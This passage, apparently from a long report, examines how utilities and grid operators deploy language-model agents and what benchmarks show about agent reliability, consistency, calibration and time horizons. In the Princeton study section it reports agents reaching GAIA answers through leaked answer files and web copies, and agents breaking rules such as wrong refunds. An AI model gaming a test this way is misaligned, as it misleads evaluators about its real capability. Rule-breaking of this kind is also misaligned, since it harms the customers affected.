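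Lessons from one model may not apply to the next. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a future model's risks could outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might release the model only to trusted users or in a restricted setting, or release tools the model has made instead of the model itself. Similarly, a language model could help write a new program for the pump controller at the waterworks. Engineers could test the program for as long as they liked, and the model would never have to control the pump.

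### Compared with whom?

People who run pumps make mistakes too. A tired engineer can misread a gauge or type 70 instead of 07. Rejecting a model for an error rate that the company already accepts from its staff would make little sense. If the model made fewer mistakes than the staff, every month of delay would leave the town with errors it could have avoided.

To use this argument, a company needs to know how often the model and the people fail at the same task. Only 39 per cent of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26 per cent said that no meaningful comparison existed. Among those who had evaluated alternatives, 83 per cent preferred the agent. Some of the interviewed teams said that their agents were ten times faster than people. But a fast, popular agent can still make more serious mistakes than the people it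 replaces.

Error counts alone can also mislead. Suppose the engineers choose a bad speed 20 times a year, and each mistake wastes $100 of electricity, for a total of $2,000. The model makes only five such mistakes, but while four cost $100 each, the fifth bursts a pipe and costs $50,000. Its total is $50,400, about 25 times the engineers' total. The model also has to beat the company's whole existing arrangement, in which engineers work with a conventional controller and alarms and correct some mistakes before they cause harm.

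How much is lost by delaying deployment depends on what the model is for. Among the teams with deployed agents, 80 per cent said they wanted higher productivity and 72 per cent to save staff time, while only 12 per cent mentioned reducing risk. Pan and colleagues note that reduced risk takes longer to measure, which may partly explain the low figure. Still, for most of these systems, a delay would mainly have meant losing time and money. Those losses matter, especially to a clinic short of staff, but they are a weaker reason for exposing the public to a new danger than preventing accidents would be.

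The waterworks could collect the missing figures without putting its customers at risk. For a year, the model would make its hourly proposals in read-only mode while the engineers ran the pumps as usual. That would give the company 8,760 pairs of decisions to compare, made in the same weather and with the same valves closed. The company would have to estimate the results of the model's choices by simulation, since nobody would have tried them on the real pipes.

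## How infrastructure operators already use language models

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), a grid operator, already does something similar to the waterworks' read-only trial. Every night, agents built on language models check planned work on power plants and power lines in the western United States, and people decide in the morning what to do about the results. CAISO uses these agents in its regular work, while many of the other systems that both sides cite are prototypes or research projects.

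### Checking outages in California

The owners of power plants and transmission lines must ask permission before switching them off for repairs. Two of these planned outages may be harmless separately but leave a city dependent on a single line if they overlap, so someone has to check the requests against one another. CAISO does this for much of the western United States. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission lines every day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing a day's outages takes analysts around 40 hours, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

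Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built the agents with CAISO, so this is a supplier's account of its own product, though an unusually specific one. One agent reviews the next day's outages overnight, checks how they have been modelled and how they would affect the market, compares them with past outages and writes a report that flags anything odd. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used. A third watches critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change. Some agents combine these jobs and start work when an event triggers them.

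All of these uses are advisory. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro describes no agent that can approve an outage or switch a line.

The agents process more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, and looking up a procedure or a wiring diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes. These figures measure speed, but Khuhro doesn't give the number of conflicts the agents missed, the number of false flags or the hours analysts have saved. Analysts can't have saved much time if they still check every request, but if they check only the flagged ones, they depend on the agents to flag every dangerous combination.

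Someone raised this problem at the engineering conference where CAISO presented the system, asking how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the AI with older methods, validating it separately for each use, and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. The advice is reasonable, but people can catch the model's mistakes only in the requests they look at.

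Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who spoke on the same panel, said that a general-purpose model working with grid data may invent data categories or write a database query in the wrong language. Anderson added that out-of-date readings can produce invalid answers and, in the worst case, contribute to a cascading failure. To address these problems, Anderson proposed giving agents one well-maintained source of data and having them call conventional grid software for the calculations.

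### Assistants for the control room

Other developers want language models to help the people who run the grid minute by minute. A fault can set off many alarms at once, and an operator has to work out which came first and which matter. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation, has built an assistant called aLLarMa that answers plain-language questions about alarms and explains the results. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and states that guardrails in the design eliminate hallucinations (EPRI, 2026).

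If the model only writes a query and ordinary software fetches the records, the model cannot add a false alarm to the list. Its query could still specify the wrong substation or hour, and its explanation of a real alarm could be wrong.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory, is working on a similar alarm tool that adds the location, priority and time available to act. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) also covers eGridGPT, an assistant for control-room staff. NLR next plans to connect eGridGPT to a fully automated digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. An operator could then ask what would happen if a certain line failed and get an answer from the simulation. EPRI and NLR present these tools as concepts and research, which is evidence of what the industry wants but not of how well the tools work during a real fault.

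### What regulators have found

On 13 October 2026, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the US power grid, published the lessons from their audits over the previous 12 months. Their report is useful because suppliers and laboratories choose which projects to publicise, while auditors also see companies that have nothing to advertise.

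*FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an analysis by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in the computing environments that the CIP rules cover. Companies generally had these tools under control, but they differed in how they handled the tools' access to grid systems and to sensitive information about those systems.

FERC's examples of what it calls "super intelligence" tools are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. Despite the label, these are the same products many offices use to summarise documents and draft emails.

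Such a tool can cause trouble even if it doesn't control any equipment. Suppose a power company allows one engineer to see a substation's network drawings, which would be valuable to an attacker, and the engineer asks an AI assistant to summarise them. The company now has to know whether the assistant stores the drawings, whether its supplier can read them, and whether a colleague without permission could get the same details by asking the assistant.

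AI seems to have become a more prominent concern within a year. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) lists the previous year's lessons as small distributed generators, checks on outside contractors and cloud services. However, FERC audits only a few companies each year and does not publish the individual audits, so "increasingly" can't be converted into a share of the industry. The finding also doesn't show how many of the tools could do more than read.

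What a tool can do may also change after a company approves it. Keirsten Brager, who wrote the second Ampyx analysis, lists changes that should reopen the approval, such as a connection to a new database, a new version of the model, or permissions that let a read-only assistant submit or carry out actions. Suppliers can make some of these changes without the utility asking for them. A company might approve an assistant for searching manuals and find a year later that it can also file work orders.

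Brager connects this with another of FERC's findings. In two cases, a parent company or contractor controlled generators for several firms from a single control point. Each firm had rated its systems as low impact, although together the systems met the criteria for medium impact, which brings stricter rules. FERC did not attribute this to AI, but the same mistake would be easy to make with an AI tool if ten small plants each approved it separately and nobody considered what would happen if it failed at all ten.

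On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The utilities will also have to report on their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as examples of that use.

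A utility might well use a language model to answer customers' questions, but it can also use image recognition to inspect its equipment and a predictive model to forecast outages. The New York reports will be most useful if they distinguish between these technologies and describe what each tool can access.

### Nuclear plants, hospitals and emergency calls

In other sectors too, companies have mostly started with documents. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that staff at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear power station in California, would use generative AI on site to search the plant's records. The software, made by a start-up called Atomic Canyon, finds and summarises documents and has no control over the reactor. The risk is that a technician follows an outdated procedure because the software listed it first, so staff still need to check that they have the current version.

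Hospitals use language models on a much larger scale to write clinical notes. The software records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The Permanente Medical Group, which treats patients of the US health-care company Kaiser Permanente, reported in 2025 that its doctors had used such software in more than 2.5 million appointments and saved over 15,000 hours. That is about 22 seconds per appointment. The model's role is advisory because the doctor signs the note, but a wrong dose in the draft can affect later treatment if a tired doctor misses it.

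Some US emergency-call centres have gone further and let a voice agent act unattended, with nobody approving each answer. Snohomish County in Washington State is one of several places where an agent from Aurelian answers the non-emergency line. It takes reports of things like noisy neighbours and transfers urgent calls to a human dispatcher. Most of the calls are trivial, but the agent has to recognise when someone having a heart attack has called the wrong number.

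### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy wants AI to do much more on the grid. Its Genesis Mission, a national programme involving all 17 of the department's national laboratories, combines AI, supercomputers and scientific data (PNNL, 2026). Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the programme funds tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the studies required before a new power plant or data centre can connect.

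The Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets targets of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10 per cent. The department says the government is involved because utilities have the data but little tolerance for risk and a limited ability to develop new technology. It can offer them test sites with real grid equipment, where a failed experiment would not cause a blackout.

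Much of the Genesis grid work does not use language models. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project to develop GridFM, a model trained on power-grid data. GridFM is meant to simulate what happens when large new users of electricity connect, with a goal of a billion scenarios in 24 hours. *From Vision to Reality*, also from Brookhaven, reports that researchers have tested related software on the layout of a real transmission grid. A real layout is a harder test than an invented one, but the software is still a long way from use in a control room.

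Language models play a larger part in GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory. An operator might ask whether the grid would survive a hurricane. One agent fetches the weather forecast and works out which equipment could fail. Conventional software then calculates how electricity would flow through the remaining equipment and whether any line would be overloaded. The language model chooses the steps, passes inputs to the software and explains the result. Every number comes from established tools, which is meant to prevent hallucinated figures.

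This division of labour is sensible because the grid software is far better tested than the model. But the model can still send the software the wrong request. If the operator asks about line 14 and the model passes on line 41, the calculation will be accurate but the advice will be useless or even harmful. A developer therefore has to test the model's requests as well as the final numbers.

Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* reports that the system consistently produced correct results on standard grid models with language models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The laboratory's article gives no error rate and no example of a utility using the system. NLR is developing similar agents for planning studies. In NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, experts remain responsible for checking the assumptions, validating the results and approving decisions.

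### How well models do the work

EPRI has tested how well language models answer questions about electric power. EPRI says the questions came from 94 specialists in 35 fields, and Electrical India's *EPRI Publishes First Electric Sector Benchmarking Results of Public LLMs* reports that there were more than 2,100 questions. E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* ranks the five commercial models in this order: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

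Each model took the test three times, and EPRI reported the middle score. It also calculated weighted scores, in which a hard question counted three times as much as an easy one and a medium question twice as much. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that got 90 per cent of the easy questions right, 70 per cent of the medium ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones would have an ordinary average of 70 per cent and a weighted score of about 63 per cent.

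EPRI (2026) found that the leading models got 83 to 86 per cent of multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points, and on expert-level questions the top models scored 46 to 71 per cent. The lower figures are more relevant to a utility, because its engineers don't have a list of possible answers that includes the right one.

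Access to web search raised scores by only 2 to 4 points, and it sometimes brought in irrelevant or misleading pages. Looking things up can still be useful. CAISO's agent searches the organisation's own procedures, which should be far more dependable than web results, and cites them so that a reviewer can check. But a utility shouldn't assume a model will answer correctly just because it can search.

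OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all released newer models since this test, and EPRI now updates its results on *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* as it evaluates new ones. The original scores still fairly describe what utilities could buy when some of them began using these tools, but they are a poor guide to what the best model can do at the end of 2026.

Question-and-answer tests also leave out most of what an agent does. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) describes a system for managing heating, cooling, batteries and solar panels in buildings. One agent receives a request and makes a plan, and 11 specialist agents carry it out using 72 software tools. The team recorded whether the system made the right plan, chose the right agent and tool, and gave the tool the right inputs. This kind of test could catch an agent that confused line 14 with line 41.

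Jiang and colleagues tested 25 combinations of models, each in three arrangements, on 53 cases, for a total of 3,975 runs. That is a large number for comparing the combinations, but the agents faced only 53 different cases, all in a simulated building. Jiang and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to let agents learn by trial and error in real buildings because of the safety risks, cost and time. They add that many building studies described as "agentic" use a language model only to answer questions.

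Results were weaker for an assistant that checks the security of industrial networks. *Leveraging Large Language Models for OT Network Configuration Analysis* (Colletto, Todaro and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 8B, a small model that a company can run on its own computers. The model extracts recommendations from security standards and turns them into a form, which the user fills in with details of the network. It then judges whether the network follows each recommendation. If details are missing, it is instructed to answer that it cannot verify the point.

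An earlier version used a program that measures how similar two sentences are. It failed because it often rated sentences with opposite meanings as similar, such as "remote access is disabled" and "remote access is enabled". Replacing the program with a language model helped with such distinctions, but overall accuracy was still only 60 to 67 per cent.

The harm from the third of answers that are wrong depends on the mistake. Wrongly reporting a problem wastes an hour of an engineer's time, while wrongly reporting that a factory-set password has been changed may let an attacker into the system. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and newer models of the same size are better, so its score is not a reason to reject the whole idea. Still, the assistant was meant for sites with little security expertise, where staff would be least likely to notice its mistakes.

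### When the model is unavailable

Many companies use language models over the internet, on the supplier's computers. These services sometimes fail, which leaves companies unable to use even an accurate model. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services were down or badly disrupted for more than four hours after its engineers installed new monitoring software. The disruption affected ChatGPT and other companies' products that relied on OpenAI's models.

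Suppliers usually express availability as a percentage, which can make long interruptions look small. A service that is available 99.5 per cent of the time is unavailable for about 44 hours a year, so a supplier could have ten outages as long as OpenAI's in a single year and still reach that level. At 99.9 per cent, the service is unavailable for just under nine hours a year, and at 99.99 per cent, for about 53 minutes.

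A utility's own internet connection can fail too. If the model is available 99.5 per cent of the time and the connection 99.9 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, both will be working 99.4 per cent of the time. The utility would be without the model for about 52 hours a year.

The timing of downtime matters as much as the total. Forty-four hours spread over many quiet nights might be a nuisance, but 44 hours during a storm could leave an operator without help on the two busiest days of the year. Storms bring down phone lines and power supplies, so a remote model is more likely to be unreachable when a utility has the most work for it.

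A second supplier protects a utility best when the two services fail independently. If each is available 99.5 per cent of the time, both will then be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if the two suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, or the utility reaches both through the same cable, one fault could cut off both.

Running the model on site removes the need for an internet connection. EPRI's alarm assistant can work on a server or even a laptop, using an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. *Testing Fine Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* (2026) recommends local models because sensitive grid data never has to leave the company. In EPRI's tests, open-weight models scored about 81 per cent on multiple-choice questions, 2 to 5 points below the leading commercial models. For a utility that mainly wants to search its manuals,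 that may be an acceptable loss of accuracy for a tool that works during a storm. The utility would have to maintain the computers itself, though, and a small waterworks may not have anyone who can.

CAISO's arrangement lies in between. Khuhro writes that OATI runs the system only in its own data centres, so an outage at a public chatbot service should not stop it, but a failure at OATI could. If the nightly report didn't arrive, CAISO's analysts would have to do the 40 hours of review by hand, which would take five people a full day. This is manageable as long as CAISO still employs enough analysts who know how to do it. If it cut the team because the agents were fast, one missed report could leave hundreds of requests unchecked.

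Continuous control needs a faster fallback. At the waterworks, each pump speed the model proposes could expire after an hour. If no new proposal arrived in time, the conventional controller would take over, even if nobody had noticed that the model was gone. This would also work when the service was slow or returned errors, which is harder to spot than a complete failure. The company could test this by disconnecting the model for a day every month, ideally without telling the staff which day.

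## How reliable are current models when measured?

A waterworks can disconnect its model for a day to test whether staff can manage without it, but they also need to know how often the model makes mistakes and whether a newer one would make fewer. If reliability rises with capability, a utility that finds today's models too erratic can wait and buy a better one. But models could also get much better at hard tasks and still fail unpredictably at routine ones.

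Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University provide the most detailed evidence that reliability lags behind. Results from newer tests on simple questions and long software tasks are more hopeful, partly because these tests measure something different.

### Two agents with the same average

Imagine two agents that each file 90 per cent of a waterworks' repair orders correctly. The first fails on every order that includes a handwritten note, which is a tenth of them, and succeeds on the rest. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing each time it files any order. If the same order, without a note, comes up on eight nights, the first agent gets it right every time, but the second has only a 43 per cent chance of getting all eight right (0.9 to the power of 8).

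Staff can stop giving handwritten orders to an agent that fails only on those, but they would have to check everything done by an agent that fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of its tasks may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable where nobody reviews its work.

Their consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's pass rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. An agent that passed each task 80 per cent of the time would score only 0.36.

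This formula corrects the one in the first version of the study, which overestimated the variance between runs. The earlier formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so an agent that passed four runs out of five appeared as inconsistent as one that passed two or three. Four readers noticed the error, and the team recalculated its results for the final version.

### What the Princeton team tested

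Rabanser and colleagues built 15 agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and gave them tasks from two existing benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or pay refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys.

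Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model supported that setting. The team then reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the logs for broken rules, so the safety scores depend on that model's judgement.

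This produced twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Coping with tool faults; with changed data formats; with reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the violations are |

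Calibration differs from discrimination, which is higher confidence on successes than on failures. An agent that attempts 100 repair orders, completes 70 and states 70 per cent confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But it has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help staff find the 30 failures. The study measures discrimination by taking every possible pair of one success and one failure and calculating how often the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is about as good as a coin toss.

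An agent's stated confidence can also be far too low and still help staff find its failures. If it states 40 per cent for every order it completes and 30 per cent for every order it fails, staff could find all the failures by checking the orders with the lower number.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 tasks and causes a catastrophe in the hundredth would score 0.99 for safety.

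The agent that ranks second for reliability broke a rule in about 6 per cent of its tasks, yet its safety score is 0.97. Adding safety to the average as a fourth component would have raised its overall score from 0.86 to 0.89. Rabanser and colleagues instead leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit.

### The latest scores

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranks the agents by overall reliability, averaged over the two benchmarks. These five of its 15 rows show the spread:

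| Rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 6 (GPT-5.5) | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

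Across all 15 agents, reliability rises slowly with accuracy, by about 0.03 for every ten points of accuracy in a linear fit. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

The overall score is a rougher guide to reliability than the separate measures, for two reasons. First, an agent that always reports 100 per cent confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score rises with its accuracy even if it gets no better at recognising its own mistakes. Second, most agents already score close to 1 for coping with tool faults and changed formats, so that part of the average has little room to rise.

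**Outcome consistency is still low.** GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, which means that over five runs per task, it passed some runs and failed others on roughly 30 to 45 per cent of tasks. The agent in last place scored higher, at 0.80, because it failed most tasks every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more.

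Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but to take them in a different order. This may not matter when an agent searches manuals, but it would matter at the waterworks if an agent sometimes opened one valve before closing another and sometimes after.

Calibration has improved. Early models often gave high confidence estimates for tasks they then failed. The estimates from newer models, especially the Claude models, are much closer to their actual success rates.

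**Discrimination has not kept up.** It has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and even got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent in the table has a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence barely helps identify which of its answers are wrong. A utility that sent the least confident tenth of this agent's answers to an engineer would catch only slightly more mistakes than if it sent a random tenth.

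**Rewording still causes failures.** The top-ranked agent lost about a sixth of its accuracy on reworded versions of the same requests. Most agents handled a broken tool better than a reworded request. Operators word their requests differently, so a utility that tests an agent with one engineer's phrasing may overestimate how well it will do with another's.

The newest models break rules less often than earlier ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a few severe ones could rule out an agent for high-stakes work.

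The team argues that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. A sufficiently capable agent would also be consistent, but only at or near perfect accuracy, and no agent in the table gets above 80 per cent.

### Leaked answers and missing models

While preparing the final version, the team discovered that agents could reach GAIA's correct answers in three ways. Each task's file also contained the answer, and the agent had access to the folder that held it. The names of other folders revealed that the task came from GAIA. Copies of the answers were also on the web, and the team found many cases of an agent going straight to a known copy.

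The researchers removed the answers and the revealing names, and blocked common sites that host copies. They also fixed faults that had hindered agents, such as missing software that made them fail every task with an Excel file. The leaks could have inflated consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that copies the right answer will be right on every run.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the table includes no models from the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 generations. The results are good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy until mid-2026, but they don't show whether it still does.

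The team used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one might give different scores. It also ran its agents at a temperature of zero, which removes one source of variation, so agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than those in the table.

### Answers from the web

Reliability has improved least on GAIA, the more relevant benchmark for an agent that works on the open internet. In τ-bench, an agent has a short list of tools and a customer who responds to its actions, whereas on the web it can choose from countless pages, and what it finds on one affects where it goes next.

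Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models tolerated rewording on τ-bench, but the same kind of rewording caused pronounced drops in performance for several models on GAIA. They explain that an agent that reads a question slightly differently may follow an entirely different search strategy, and each later step then builds on the first misunderstanding. The number of steps and the cost also varied more from run to run on GAIA than on τ-bench.

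The same model can be much more consistent on one task than on another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. A utility therefore can't assume that a model will be as consistent when it researches spare parts online as it was on a customer-service test.

Web search alone doesn't add much accuracy, as EPRI found with its questions about electric power. GAIA's questions have known answers, so testers can tell when an agent has picked the wrong page. An engineer who asks which pump seal is compatible with a new disinfectant may have no answer key, and would have to read the agent's sources to check the answer. These problems arise even with ordinary web pages, and deliberately hostile pages add another.

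Live web pages also make testing harder because they change between runs, so some of the variation on GAIA may come from the web rather than the agent. A test can also become easier over time as people post the answers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because an agent that was reliable when tested may not be a few months later.

### Simple questions, sixteen times

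*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, tested much newer models on much easier tasks. It has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four that test the same skill at the same difficulty but vary the names, layout or details.

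The team ran each question six times on 18 models, without tools. From these runs, it calculated the chance that a model gets one question right on one try, and the chance that it gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The second figure is much lower:

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
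| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on one try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right all 16 times. The table also shows progress on this stricter score. It rose by nine points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while accuracy on one try rose by one. Claude Fable's stricter score rose by 24 points from one version to the next.

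The Google and Princeton results conflict less than they seem to. The Google score counts only correct answers, so it must rise as a model approaches perfect accuracy. The Princeton consistency score also gives credit for failing every time. A utility choosing a model for a fixed, simple job would care more about the Google score, because it needs the model to be correct as well as consistent.

The failures of GPT-6.2 Astra are also unusually repeatable, much more like those of the agent that always fails on handwritten notes than those of the one that fails at random. If its errors were random, it would get all 16 answers to a question right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16), but it did so 92 per cent of the time. It answered about 2 per cent of the questions wrongly on practically every run and was inconsistent on very few others.

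Nothing obvious marks the questions that models fail. Among the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In most families with a failure, the model failed only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. A utility could test a model a hundred times on one photograph of a valve panel, get the right answer every time, and then get a wrong answer on a photograph taken from a slightly different position.

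Models from different companies can fail on the same case, which weakens the protection a utility gets from having one supplier's model check another's. In one family of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

People and models tended to struggle with different tasks. Models almost always got logical deduction right, although it was people's weakest area, but counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest tasks. About 73 per cent of all wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction, or by miscounting. Many were near misses, such as a count off by one.

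For infrastructure, this suggests giving a model the sensor reading as a number rather than a photograph of a gauge. More computing time won't make up for poor vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its stricter score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. An operator who reduces reasoning to save money or time can therefore lose a lot of reliability elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra's stricter score fell from 92 to 74 per cent at its low reasoning setting.

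The team deliberately biased the exam against models by keeping only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had got wrong, so the scores don't give the error rate on everyday requests. One person working alone got the original question in each family right 91 per cent of the time, which is below the leading models' score on one try. The team didn't ask people the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score for the stricter test. Because each task is a single question, the exam doesn't measure how an agent's errors build up over a long job.

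### Longer tasks and compounding errors

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will get through 20 steps without a mistake 82 per cent of the time, but through 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. To get through 100 steps without a mistake 99 per cent of the time, it would have to make no more than about one error in 10,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the task fail. Agents can often fix their mistakes, for example when a program they have written fails a test. If the agent with a 1 per cent error rate noticed and fixed nine mistakes out of ten, it would complete the 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the agent gets feedback that reveals its mistakes.

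METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how reliably models complete tasks of different lengths. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people.

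Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for most infrastructure work, and horizons shrink fast as the required success rate rises. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If GPT-5's curve kept the same shape, its horizon at 99 per cent would be about 30 seconds. A model with a curve of that shape and a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours would have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80 per cent and about 6 minutes at 99 per cent.

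These last figures are only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50 and 80 per cent have. That would be good news, because the length of the tasks a model can do dependably would then be growing as fast as the length of those it can do half the time.

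*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that, in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Within that range, the time a person needs is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

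METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would lengthen or shorten each horizon by a factor of 2.3.

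On tasks near GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of passing each task. Under the Princeton formula, the tasks it always failed would score as fully consistent, just like those it always passed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the original METR paper, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This seems to contradict the Princeton team, but both can be right. As a model improves, it may go from erratic to dependable on one-hour tasks while becoming erratic on ten-hour tasks that it used to fail every time. Testers who keep moving to harder tasks would then keep finding erratic agents.

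This is a reason for utilities to choose tasks well below the limit of what a model can do. If an agent can sometimes complete a day's work, a utility might give it ten-minute jobs and have a program check each result before the next job starts. Even then, success isn't guaranteed, because strong models still fail at a few tasks that look trivial, as the Google exam showed.

### Work without an answer key

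METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Its task times are also closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need than to what someone who knows the system well would need.

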